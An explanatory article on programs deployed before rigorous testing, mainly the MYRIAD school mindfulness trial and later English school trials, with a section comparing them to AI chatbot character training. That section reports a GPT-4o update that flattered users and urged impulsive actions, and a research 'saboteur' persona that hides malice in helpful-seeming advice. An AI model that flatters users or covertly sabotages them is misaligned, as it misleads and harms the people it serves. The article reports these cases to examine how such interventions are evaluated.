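# Behavioral interventions deployed before testing, from school mindfulness to AI character training

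## What counts as deploying a behavioral intervention before the evidence?

A behavioral intervention is a planned change in what people learn, hear or see, made to alter how they feel or act. In school mindfulness lessons, for example, teachers in Britain and elsewhere lead whole classes of adolescents through discussion and short exercises in noticing thoughts, feelings and bodily sensations, to try to protect their mental health. AI chatbots are a newer example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their models to be warm, honest or protective of the people who use them, and have added features such as reminders to take a break. The whole class gets the lesson, and everyone who opens the app gets the same default character, whether or not they asked for help. Prevention researchers call an intervention given to everyone in a group, regardless of need, a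 universal program.

School mindfulness followed a sequence familiar from other social programs. Well-meaning people had a plausible theory of why the lessons should help, small studies favored them, and schools adopted them widely. Researchers then ran a trial large and careful enough to show if the lessons did nothing. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) ran that trial, called MYRIAD (My Resilience in Adolescence). Their paper, *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, describes what researchers knew beforehand. The theory was that skills in attention and self-regulation underlie mental health at every level, so any pupil could gain from learning them. Reviews had reported small benefits, but the studies they covered tended to be small, followed pupils briefly or not at all after the lessons ended, and showed signs of publication bias, the tendency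 for favorable results to be published more often than others.

A program is deployed "before the evidence" if it has not yet had a test that could have shown that it doesn't work, even if it has a dozen encouraging pilot studies. Deploying a program before such a test is not always wrong. In *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science*, Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues (2015) see great promise in evaluating programs that are already widespread but have never had a randomized trial. The problem is that people sometimes treat wide adoption as if it were the result of such a trial.

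Chatbots fit the pattern loosely. The favorable early evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic describe consists largely of tests of the model's behavior and of users' reactions. It includes no small clinical trials comparable to the pilot studies of mindfulness.

### Trials, and what "no effect" can mean

A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of a thousand pupils to decide whether they get mindfulness or the usual lesson. The two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the lessons must be the cause. Comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot can't establish cause in this way, because lonely people may simply use it more.

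Randomizing individual pupils works badly within a school. A teacher cannot easily give half a class a different lesson, and pupils who learn a breathing exercise may show it to friends in the other group, a problem called contamination. A cluster-randomized trial instead randomizes whole groups, such as schools or hospital wards. MYRIAD, for example, randomized 85 schools. Contamination is the most common reason for choosing this design, according to Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*.

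The price is size. People in the same cluster resemble one another more than they resemble people elsewhere, as Giraudeau and Ravaud (2009), in *Preventing Bias in Cluster Randomised Trials*, explain, so each extra pupil from the same school adds less information than a pupil from a new one. The usual correction multiplies the sample that an individually randomized trial would need by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

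where *m* is the number of people measured in each cluster and *ρ* is the intracluster correlation, the share of all the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. In planning MYRIAD, Kuyken and colleagues assumed a *ρ* of 0.04 and 75 pupils per school, a fifth of whom would drop out. That leaves 60 pupils and a factor of 1 + 59 × 0.04, or 3.36. A correlation that looks negligible more than triples the number of children in the study. Chatbot developers can often avoid this cost, because they can give one user a new version and the next user the old one. In the software industry this is called an A/B test.

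Researchers usually report the result of a trial as an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The wellbeing questionnaire in MYRIAD had an SD of about 10 points, so a program that raised the average by 2 points would have an effect size of 0.2. Effects in large school trials tend to be much smaller than that. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, collected 141 British and American trials of programs to raise academic achievement and found an average effect size of 0.06. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means that a random pupil from the program group outscores a random pupil from the control group 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% if the program had no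 effect. For an effect size of 0.2, the figure is about 56%.

Every such estimate is uncertain, so researchers put a 95% confidence interval around it, roughly the range of true effects that are compatible with the data. Larger samples give narrower intervals. When a trial finds no difference, the interval matters far more than the estimate itself. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis imagine a trial with an estimate of exactly 0 and an interval from −0.25 to 0.25, which means the program might be useful, useless or harmful. In MYRIAD, the estimate for wellbeing was 0.02 and the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.07, which excludes the effect of 0.2 that Kuyken and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. A newspaper could report both trials as "no effect found," but only MYRIAD's is an informative null result, a finding of no difference precise enough to rule out effects large enough to matter.

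Big samples do not guarantee that precision. The median trial in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's collection had 2,386 participants, yet they classed 40% of the trials as uninformative. They used the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data would be if the program worked with how probable they would be if it did nothing. They counted a trial as uninformative if its data were less than three times as probable under the better-fitting hypothesis as under the other. The 40% therefore depends partly on their assumption that most working programs would have effects below 0.2.

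Someone also has to decide how large an effect must be to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends openly stating the smallest effect of interest, then testing whether the data exclude anything bigger in either direction. They do if a 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen bounds. The paper offers no general rule for setting the bounds, and the choice is awkward for universal programs. An effect of 0.05 is imperceptible in one pupil, but a health ministry that could buy it cheaply for a million pupils might reasonably want it, and should worry just as much about an effect of −0.05. What a null result rules out depends on the threshold, so a reader who disputes the threshold can dispute the conclusion.

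### Good conditions, ordinary conditions and stand-in measures

A program that works when its inventors deliver it can fail in an ordinary school. Gottfredson and colleagues, writing for the Society for Prevention Research, distinguish efficacy from effectiveness. Efficacy is whether an intervention works under optimal conditions, usually with researchers controlling the delivery, as when expert instructors teach mindfulness to small groups of willing pupils. Effectiveness is whether it works in real-world conditions, as when a history teacher fits the lessons in between other duties. Traditionally, an intervention goes through a pilot study, an efficacy trial and then an effectiveness trial before it is widely used.

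MYRIAD tested effectiveness. Its result doesn't rule out a benefit from better teaching or keener pupils, but an education department deciding what to put in every timetable needs to know what ordinary delivery achieves. The same distinction applies to chatbots. A study in which recruited adults talk to a model for ten minutes each weekday on an assigned topic is closer to a test of efficacy. A test of effectiveness would measure what the same model does for people who open the app alone at two in the morning.

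Even a well-run trial can measure the wrong thing. Some trials measure a surrogate outcome, which is easy to collect and stands in for the result people care about. Cardiologists, for example, measure blood pressure because strokes take years to happen. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) define a surrogate as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. They warn that surrogates can mislead about benefit, and that trials relying on them provide less information about harm because such trials are typically smaller and shorter.

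Chatbot companies collect a lot of data on surrogate outcomes. OpenAI explains in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. That may be true, but return visits would also rise if users were becoming dependent, and the count alone cannot distinguish usefulness from dependence.

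Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by an intervention meant to help. Mindfulness exercises ask adolescents to become more aware of unpleasant thoughts as well as pleasant ones, and Kuyken and colleagues raise the possibility that this makes matters worse for some of them. An average can hide such harm. If half a class improves and the other half deteriorates by the same amount, the effect size is zero. Researchers find this harm only if they look for it, and Gottfredson and colleagues list measuring iatrogenic effects as desirable in an efficacy trial, not as a requirement.

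### Persona, character training and wellbeing behavior

A model's persona is the character it shows to its users, whatever produced it. A single line in a prompt, such as an instruction to write as a burnt-out employee, can produce a persona for the length of a conversation. Character training takes place after the initial stage of training and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give it stable traits, values and manner. Lambert, in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, describes character training as the main way companies shape a chatbot's default personality.

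Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training* and used it to give small models eleven personas. Some, such as the sarcastic and poetic personas, were matters of style. The "loving" persona validates feelings and offers gentle support. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, while the "sycophantic" one always agrees and excuses the user's mistakes. When the researchers asked where to buy steroids, the models in their published examples all declined to help, but a caring version gently suggested healthier approaches and a sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger.

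The same procedure also produced a saboteur character that hides malice in seemingly helpful advice. Lambert says these methods can instill any trait, good or bad. Successfully training a character therefore doesn't show that the character is good for anyone. It may be hard, for example, to validate a distressed user's feelings without excusing their mistakes. Lambert adds that the core trade-offs of character training are unknown as of 2026.

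Some character training is too minor to count as a behavioral intervention, such as training a model to stop opening its answers with "Certainly," which only changes its wording. But training a model to be warm toward a grieving user, in the hope that the user will feel less alone, is an intervention in the same sense as a mindfulness lesson.

A wellbeing behavior is narrower: a model response or product feature meant to benefit the user's mental health or healthy use.

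- **Break reminders.** In August 2025 OpenAI added a message to long ChatGPT sessions asking whether it was a good time for a break.
- **Referral to crisis lines.** In December 2025 Anthropic described a small model that scans Claude conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers a banner with helplines.
- **Declining to flatter.** Anthropic trains Claude against sycophancy, which it defines as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would really benefit them.
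- **Encouraging human contact.** Anthropic also wants Claude to point people in distress toward trusted friends and family, as well as professionals.

The banner and the break reminder are separate from the model's character. A company could turn either off for some users without changing that character, which makes them easier to test than warmth or honesty.

### Behaving as intended, pleasing users, helping users

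OpenAI's break reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." An engineer can verify that the reminder appears after a long session, and counting taps on the second button gives some idea of whether users welcome it. Neither check shows whether the reminder helps people sleep better or feel less lonely. To find that out, someone would have to withhold it from a random group of users and later compare sleep and loneliness in the two groups.

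Developers mostly publish evidence that their models behave as intended. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. The model improved substantially, but the test did not measure any user's health. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance. It acknowledged that there were still open questions about what good AI guidance is and how to measure it.

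Whether users like a model is a separate question, and the answer can be misleading. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to the company's post-mortem, quoted in Willison (2025), A/B tests had seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Once released, it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began rolling it back three days after the release. The episode shows that users' approval in a test was a poor safeguard, but it does not establish that users were worse off, because OpenAI raised mental health as a concern without reporting a measured effect on it.

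Showing that users are better off requires a comparison group and an outcome measured in the users themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, collected evidence on all three claims in one project. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning inclined to present itself as humanlike and build a personal bond. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the adjustment worked as intended. In the main trial, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points out of 100 more engaging than the versions that avoided a bond. After four weeks of conversations, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

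A behavior can also help people who dislike it. A user may resent a model that refuses to praise a bad business plan and still be better off for the refusal, much as a lesson may bore a pupil and still do some good. Neither low nor high ratings would show whether such a behavior had worked.

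## What did the largest trial of school mindfulness find?

MYRIAD tested .b (pronounced "dot-be"), a course that thousands of teachers had trained to deliver before the results came out. The course has ten 40-minute classroom lessons and four follow-up sessions for pupils aged 11 to 18, according to Foundations (2025), a British body that assesses evidence on support for children and families. Pupils learn about the brain's role in emotion. In one exercise, also called .b, they pause, breathe and feel their feet on the floor. Some pupils use another exercise, "beditation," to get to sleep.

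Richard Burnett and Chris Cullen founded the charity behind the course, the Mindfulness in Schools Project, in 2009. They also co-authored an early pilot study of 522 pupils, published in 2013 with Kuyken as lead author. A couple of months after the lessons ended, pupils who had taken the course had lower depression scores than pupils in comparison schools. But the researchers had not assigned schools at random. They picked mindfulness schools that already had a trained teacher, in some cases someone who had helped write the course, so the better scores may have come from the teachers or the schools. Burnett said at the time that the next step was a randomized trial, according to Mental Health Today's *Mental training can increase children's wellbeing, study shows*.

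Other studies were even smaller. Vickery and Dorjee (2016), in *Mindfulness Training in Primary Schools Decreases Negative Affect and Increases Meta-Cognition*, tested Paws b, the charity's course for younger children, in three schools. In the study, 33 children took the lessons and 38 served as controls. The sample was large enough to learn whether children like the lessons (76% did), but far too small to establish that the lessons reduce negative affect or increase meta-cognition.

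Politicians were keen too. In January 2015, a cross-party group in Parliament urged every party to consider its recommendations on mindfulness for that year's election manifestos, according to Bangor University's *Mindfulness All-Party Parliamentary Group report on mindfulness in public life*. The group wanted mindfulness in schools to be a priority for development and research, and described the existing studies as showing "promising potential." The blog Mindfulness for Everyone (2015) reproduced the passage. The group's final report, *Mindful Nation UK* (Mindfulness All-Party Parliamentary Group, 2015), followed in October and proposed three "teaching schools" to pioneer the lessons, according to a summary by the blogger Ellis-Jones. Those three schools and more research would have been a fair response to the evidence at the time.

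The charity was growing much faster than that. The Mindfulness in Schools Project's *Impact Report 18/19* (2021) records that by August 2019 it had trained 5,346 teachers, who by its own estimate had taught more than 540,000 children. It was also raising money to reach a million by 2023. A year later it had trained more than 6,000 teachers, 3,959 of them for .b, according to its *Impact Report 19/20* (2021). These figures measure reach, but on a press page from around this time the charity wrote that some 400,000 pupils "have already benefited," equating taking the course with benefiting from it.

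### Ten lessons against the usual lessons

Kuyken and colleagues recruited 85 mainstream secondary schools across the UK and randomized them to teach .b or to carry on as before. One control school withdrew almost immediately, leaving 43 mindfulness schools and 41 control schools, with 8,376 pupils whose average age was 12.

MYRIAD compared mindfulness with the ordinary lessons taught in the control schools, which in Britain usually cover some mixture of relationships, sex education, and physical and mental health. Only schools that already taught these subjects adequately could enter the trial. In the mindfulness schools, about half of the classes took .b on top of their usual lessons, and about a quarter took it instead of them. Most of the others did some of each.

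The teachers first took an eight-week mindfulness course themselves, with a two-hour session each week and 40 minutes of practice a day. They then attended a four-day workshop on teaching .b. Before they taught any pupil in the study, they taught the whole course to a different class with an experienced mentor. The researchers recorded the lessons and had independent assessors rate a random selection.

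Pupils filled in questionnaires on three main outcomes: risk of depression, wellbeing, and social, emotional and behavioral difficulties. They knew which lessons they had taken, so pupils who believed in mindfulness could have given more positive answers, which would have biased the results in favor of the course. A year after the lessons began, 87% of pupils supplied data.

Kuyken, Nuthall and colleagues published the plan for the trial in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of a mindfulness training programme in schools* (2017), five years before the results. They later made one large change, moving the main comparison from two years to one because the pandemic interrupted the two-year follow-up. All the one-year data had been collected before the pandemic.

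The result is hard to attribute to hostile researchers. Kuyken had led the favorable pilot, and Mark Williams, his co-author on the trial, founded the Oxford Mindfulness Centre. *Launching the Mindful Nation UK report in the Houses of Parliament*, by the journalist Halliwell, describes Williams leading a mindfulness practice at the launch.

### No benefit at one year

The differences between the two groups were close to zero on all three main outcomes.

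| Outcome at one year | Average, mindfulness | Average, usual lessons | Effect size (95% interval) | Largest benefit inside the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of depression (higher is worse) | 17.1 | 16.6 | 0.005 (−0.05 to 0.06) | 0.05 |
| Difficulties (higher is worse) | 13.2 | 12.9 | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.02 |
| Wellbeing (higher is better) | 47.6 | 47.6 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.07) | 0.07 |

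The averages are raw, but the effect sizes adjust for pupils' starting scores. The intervals exclude a benefit above 0.07 on any of the three outcomes. A health ministry might still pay for a benefit of 0.05, and the trial can't quite rule out one of that size for depression or wellbeing. It also can't rule out an equally large harm for depression.

The estimated gain in wellbeing was 0.2 points on a scale from 14 to 70. The pilot's estimate on the same questionnaire was 3 points, with an interval from 0 to 6. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the pilot was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a very large one.

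Pupils' mental health got worse in both groups during the trial, with average depression scores rising from about 13.5 to about 17. The control schools show that this would have happened without the .b lessons, but a school that measured only its own pupils before and after .b might have concluded that the lessons were making them depressed.

Kuyken and colleagues also examined 28 secondary outcomes and found some evidence of a difference on five, with the mindfulness pupils doing worse on all five. Right after the lessons, these pupils reported more hyperactivity and inattention, more symptoms of panic and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and lower mindfulness skills. At one year, they still reported more hyperactivity and inattention, and their teachers reported more emotional symptoms in them. Most of these differences were below 0.1 SD, and the largest, in the teachers' reports, was about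 0.16 SD.

Some of this could be luck. The researchers made 59 secondary comparisons over the two time points, so about three would cross the usual significance threshold by chance even if the lessons did nothing. Six did, counting hyperactivity twice. Chance results should go in both directions, so it is suspicious that all six went the same way. But the questionnaires overlap (a pupil who reports panic will often report other symptoms too), so the six results aren't independent evidence. Kuyken and colleagues took the pattern seriously enough to advise a pause before any further expansion of universal mindfulness lessons. They recorded no serious adverse events caused by the lessons.

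Jones, Ball and colleagues published the trial's two-year results in November 2026, in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*. They analyzed the two waves of schools separately because the pandemic had delayed the second wave's follow-up to about 29 months. They found no benefit for depression or difficulties in either wave, and the small harms from the first year had mostly disappeared. In the second wave, though, pupils from mindfulness schools scored 1.0 point higher on wellbeing (interval 0.2 to 1.8), an effect size of about 0.1.

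This may be a real, delayed benefit, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 42% of the second wave answered, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. Among the pupils who did answer, the gain was 0.8 points, and the interval included zero (−0.3 to 1.9). The delayed benefit was also the only favorable result among six main comparisons. Jones and colleagues concluded that .b, as delivered in the trial, is not indicated for 11-to-14-year-olds.

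### Why the lessons could look cost-effective

In their 2022 results, Kuyken and colleagues put the probability that the lessons were cost-effective at 83%. This seems to conflict with their finding that the lessons had no detectable benefit, but what the 83% measures explains the difference.

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses thresholds of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to judge whether a treatment is worth buying. In MYRIAD, mindfulness pupils gained 0.012 more QALYs than the others, or roughly four days of full health. At £20,000 per QALY, that is worth £240. The course cost £70.73 per pupil, but when hospital visits and other services were included, mindfulness pupils cost only about £7 more than the others. The best estimate is therefore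 a net gain of about £233 per pupil.

That guess is extremely uncertain. The interval for the QALY difference runs from −0.015 to 0.038, and the interval for the cost difference runs from £128 less to £142 more. The 83% is the probability of any net gain, however small. A significance test on the same QALY difference gives a p-value of 0.39, so if the lessons had no effect, a gap at least that big would still appear 39% of the time. Both results weakly favor the lessons. Someone who had to choose today and cared only about the best bet could reasonably act on that, but it isn't evidence that the lessons worked.

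Whether mindfulness appears cost-effective also depends on the choice of measure. The quality-of-life scores used to calculate the QALYs were almost identical at one year (0.824 with mindfulness and 0.823 without). When the researchers used the trial's three main outcomes instead, the probability that mindfulness was cost-effective fell below 40%.

### Pupils came to the lessons but did not practise

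For .b to work as intended, pupils had to attend the lessons, practise the exercises and actually acquire the skills. MYRIAD measured each step.

Pupils attended 9.0 of the 10 lessons on average, and teachers covered 83% of the curriculum, but pupils rarely practised at home. On a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (almost every day), their home practice averaged 1.16 during the course and 0.83 at one year. Jones and colleagues reported that between 70% and 90% of pupils had practised outside lessons three times at most.

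Many pupils didn't like the course. On average, pupils rated it 4.7 out of 10, with ratings clustered at both extremes and in the middle. In written comments, some described getting better at controlling their emotions. Others were bored, felt incompetent, or disliked having their attention drawn to difficult thoughts.

The charity's own surveys are much more positive. In the Mindfulness in Schools Project's *Impact Report 21/22* (2024), 76% of 1,436 pupils found .b enjoyable and 73% found it useful. One likely reason for the gap is that MYRIAD asked pupils in every participating class, while the charity relies on teachers to send in surveys, and teachers whose classes disliked the ten-week course are probably less inclined to do so. In 2018/19, the charity's figures for .b came from just 62 class surveys, although 3,601 teachers had trained to teach it.

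The lessons did not improve pupils' mindfulness skills either. Straight after the course, mindfulness pupils scored 0.6 points lower than the others on a 40-point questionnaire about these skills, and at one year there was no difference. *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the same data with a different method and found a tiny improvement. Which lessons pupils received explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how much their mindfulness changed, so neither analysis shows a meaningful improvement.

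In the trial, pupils whose mindfulness skills improved, for whatever reason, tended to have better mental health a year later. This is compatible with the theory and suggests that a course that really taught the skills might help. But it is only a correlation. A pupil whose life is getting easier may well find it easier to pay attention, and will then score as both more mindful and less depressed.

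### Pupils who were already struggling

Montero-Marin and colleagues also looked for groups of pupils who fared differently from the average. They used a statistical model to sort pupils into groups at low and high risk of mental health problems, based on their scores and circumstances before the lessons began.

High-risk pupils did worse with mindfulness than with the usual lessons. At one year their depression scores were 1.47 points higher (interval 0.37 to 2.57) and their wellbeing scores 0.88 points lower (interval −1.71 to −0.05). Both differences are around 0.1 SD, which the researchers described as too small to be clinically relevant. The trial also found weak evidence that the youngest pupils had more depressive symptoms straight after the course.

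This analysis was exploratory. Montero-Marin and colleagues tested many possible influences on three outcomes at two time points without correcting for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that the number of significant results was no higher than chance would produce. Still, greater awareness of unpleasant thoughts could plausibly do harm, particularly if a short course gives a troubled child little help in dealing with them. The researchers concluded that .b may be contraindicated for pupils with existing or emerging symptoms. On this evidence alone, a school would be justified in excusing a struggling pupil from the lessons, but not in telling parents that the lessons harm such pupils.

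### Some benefit for teachers

The teachers seem to have gained more than the pupils. Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) followed 672 teachers in *Effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training compared with normal school provision*. After teaching the course, those in mindfulness schools were less emotionally exhausted than those in control schools, with an effect size of −0.22 (interval −0.38 to −0.05). They also rated their schools higher for leadership (0.24) and respectful climate (0.26). These effects were larger than any the pupils reported on the main outcomes.

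At one year, the difference in burnout was no longer significant, and respect was the only climate rating that still showed an improvement. At two years, Jones and colleagues again found lower stress and better climate ratings among second-wave teachers. However, only about half the teachers were still responding, and several of the results disappeared when the analysis left out estimated scores.

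The school climate result calls for caution because the ratings came from teachers who had taken part and knew that their school had invested in mindfulness. Pupils also rated their schools, and at one year they saw no difference in how respectful the two groups of schools were. The effect on burnout is easier to believe, because these teachers could take an eight-week course designed for adults, while the control teachers had no extra training. If the course caused the effect, a school could offer it to staff without giving the lessons to children.

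### Were the teachers, the age group or the dose wrong?

The charity welcomed the research but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. In *MiSP welcomes the MYRIAD Project findings, July 2022* (2022), the Mindfulness in Schools Project pointed out that the teachers in the pilot had taught .b many times and practiced mindfulness themselves. Teachers in MYRIAD needed no prior interest in mindfulness, and most had taught the course only once before. Independent assessors gave them an average of 3.8 out of 6 for quality, a level described as "advanced beginner." The course may therefore work when it is taught by experienced teachers who practice mindfulness.

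MYRIAD cannot refute this. Montero-Marin and colleagues report that none of teaching quality, the number of lessons attended or home practice had a significant relationship with the main outcomes at one year, but their method did not compare pupils of good teachers with pupils of bad ones. It took the overall difference between mindfulness and control schools and expressed it per unit of quality or practice. For depression, the estimates were 0.12 points for each point of teaching quality and 0.40 for each point of home practice during the course. Multiplying each estimate by the corresponding average (3.8 for quality and 1.16 for practice) gives about 0.46 both times, because both estimates are the same overall difference divided by different numbers. Jones and colleagues confirm that a proper analysis of whether pupils did better in well-taught classes is still to come.

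The charity also has not shown that better teaching would make the course effective. In its fuller response to the trial, the Mindfulness in Schools Project stresses that pupils of the most skilled teachers practised more and benefited more, and that pupils who practised at home had better mental health. But nobody assigned pupils to practise, so those who did may have been more conscientious or happier to begin with. The pilot can't settle the question, because its better results could be due to its experienced teachers or its lack of randomization.

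If MYRIAD's teachers were too inexperienced after an eight-week course, a four-day workshop and a practice run with a mentor, many of the thousands of teachers already using .b may also have been too inexperienced when they started. The charity's own courses for teachers lasted three or four days, and 97% of those who took them in 2018/19 felt well equipped or extremely well equipped to teach the curriculum afterward. A course that needs a gifted and committed teacher might still be worth having, but a government could not introduce it in every school.

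The objection about age is stronger. The pupils were 11 to 14, while .b is for ages 11 to 18, and Kuyken and colleagues suggest that older adolescents may find it easier to step back and observe their own thoughts. MYRIAD did not test how older pupils, such as a class of 16-year-olds, would respond to .b. Even so, this objection does not justify teaching .b to the younger pupils.

Pupils received nearly all of the lessons, so poor delivery doesn't explain the result. Ten lessons may still be too few to change anyone's habits of attention, but a longer course would have to get pupils to practise, which most wouldn't do for the short one. Kuyken and colleagues also argue against requiring pupils to do something they dislike when it brings no clear benefit and may leave some of them worse off.

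Two features of the trial limit how widely its result applies. Every control school taught social and emotional skills reasonably well, so .b might still be better than no such lessons. Of the 5,663 schools the researchers approached, only 85, or 1.5%, both responded and qualified. These schools resembled British schools in general on measures such as size and deprivation, but they had volunteered for a demanding project on mindfulness. They were probably more enthusiastic than average, which should have helped the course.

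The Mindfulness in Schools Project conceded that scaling up had failed "in this case" and that nobody should attempt a compulsory mass roll-out. It wrote that it would continue "confidently" with teachers and schools that chose to take part. Kuyken and colleagues had concluded that enthusiasm for mindfulness had outpaced the evidence, and CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programs, rates .b "Ineffective." The charity has now trained more than 8,600 teachers and reached at least 1.1 million children, according to its *Our reach and impact*.

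## Did later school trials agree, and can such lessons do harm?

In February 2025, England's Department for Education published results from two more large trials, which tested five other ways of protecting pupils' mental health. In both, researchers randomized schools and surveyed pupils before the lessons, 3 to 6 months after they began, and 9 to 12 months after they ended. One trial included daily mindfulness exercises and, like MYRIAD, found no benefit on average. The other found stronger evidence of harm than MYRIAD had.

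### AWARE: two courses that had worked abroad

The AWARE trial (Approaches for Wellbeing and Mental Health Literacy: Research in Education) involved 12,166 pupils aged 13 and 14 in 153 schools. Some schools taught The Guide, a Canadian course about disorders such as depression and schizophrenia, the stigma attached to them, and where to find help. Others hosted Youth Aware of Mental Health (YAM), which researchers in Sweden and the United States developed to prevent suicide. Outside instructors lead YAM's role play and discussions about stress, depression and suicidal thoughts, with no teacher in the room. The remaining schools carried on as usual.

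The trial team adapted both courses with their developers' agreement. The team shortened The Guide from 10–12 hours to six sessions of up to an hour each, and spread YAM's five sessions over five weeks instead of three, according to the *Education for Wellbeing Technical Report*.

The main outcome for The Guide was how likely pupils said they were to seek help. For YAM it was emotional difficulties, measured with a questionnaire on depressive symptoms. The table gives effect sizes with 95% intervals, and a positive number means more of the outcome named in the row.

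| Course and outcome | 3 to 6 months | 9 to 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Guide: knowledge of mental health | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) | 0.10 (0.03 to 0.17) |
| The Guide: intended help-seeking | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | no detected effect |
| The Guide: emotional difficulties | no detected effect | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.15) |
| The Guide: life satisfaction | no detected effect | −0.08 (−0.13 to −0.02) |
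| YAM: emotional difficulties | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) |

Intended help-seeking is a surrogate outcome, which schools care about because pupils who ask for help should end up feeling better. The Guide would have looked like a success if follow-up had stopped at six months, but by the later follow-up its pupils were no more inclined to seek help than the others and felt slightly worse. The official briefing, *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), advised English secondary schools against using either course until researchers know more about how to prevent such harm.

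The harms amount to about half a point on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 26, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. They were secondary outcomes, and the researchers compared both courses with the same control schools, so if pupils in those schools happened to have a good year, both courses would look harmful. The later results include an extra wave of schools, bringing the total to 239 (Deighton, Hayes and colleagues, 2026, *School-based intervention study examining universal approaches for depressive symptoms and mental health*). Pupils in that wave answered the later survey in early 2021, during a pandemic lockdown. YAM pupils also reported better quality of life at the later follow-up, which is hard to reconcile with their higher depression scores.

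AWARE also did not test whether YAM prevents suicide. Earlier studies abroad found that YAM reduced suicidal thoughts and attempts, and a school that uses it for that purpose can't conclude from AWARE that it doesn't work.

### Could better delivery have rescued YAM?

Many schools never ran YAM. Some could not timetable it, and others had rules against leaving pupils without a member of staff. About 22% of the YAM pupils in one analysis received no sessions. Deighton and colleagues report that among pupils who received all five sessions, emotional difficulties fell by 33 percentile points in the short term. They suggest that the schools that dropped out masked this benefit.

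Missed lessons can reduce the average benefit, but they don't explain why the trial found none. On the usual conversion, a fall of 33 percentile points from the 50th percentile is an effect of about 0.95 SD. The researchers' model put 51% of pupils in the group that received the full course or would have done so. If half the pupils improved by 0.95 SD and the other half got no lessons and didn't change, the average improvement would be almost 0.5 SD. The trial's estimate was 0.02 in the wrong direction.

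The likely cause is the method, complier average causal effect estimation. It compares pupils who received the lessons with pupils in control schools who *would* have received them. Nobody can observe which control pupils those are, so the model infers it from characteristics such as gender and earlier difficulties. If the inference is wrong, the method compares two different kinds of pupil, and the difference between them looks like an effect of the lessons.

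### INSPIRE: five minutes a day

INSPIRE (Interventions in Schools for Promoting Wellbeing: Research in Education) was a trial involving 20,489 pupils in 213 schools. Primary pupils were 8 to 10 years old, and secondary pupils were 11 to 13. Anna Freud, a children's mental health charity, designed three programs for the trial to resemble what English schools were already doing.

Two of the three programs were five-minute daily exercises, led from January to April by school staff with half a day's training. In the mindfulness exercises, pupils focused on their breathing and tried to notice thoughts without judging them. In the relaxation exercises, they breathed deeply and tensed and released their muscles. The third program, Strategies for Safety and Wellbeing, was an eight-lesson course on recognizing feelings and knowing whom to turn to.

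Neither exercise had a detectable effect on emotional difficulties at either follow-up, according to the official INSPIRE briefing, *Effectiveness of school mental health and wellbeing promotion* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025). In the table below, a negative effect size is an improvement. The last column gives the estimated effect on pupils who did at least a moderate or a high number of minutes of the exercise.

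| Exercise | Overall effect at 3 to 6 months | Effect of doing more, in percentile points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mindfulness, primary | 0.002 (−0.08 to 0.08) | 13 to 19 worse |
| Mindfulness, secondary | −0.07 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 38 to 42 better |
| Relaxation, primary | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) | 43 to 44 better |
| Relaxation, secondary | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 25 to 30 worse |

In primary schools, the intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.10. The secondary school results are much less informative, because only 16 schools tried each exercise. Their intervals include improvements of up to 0.18 from mindfulness and 0.24 from relaxation, so the results are consistent with MYRIAD but add little to it.

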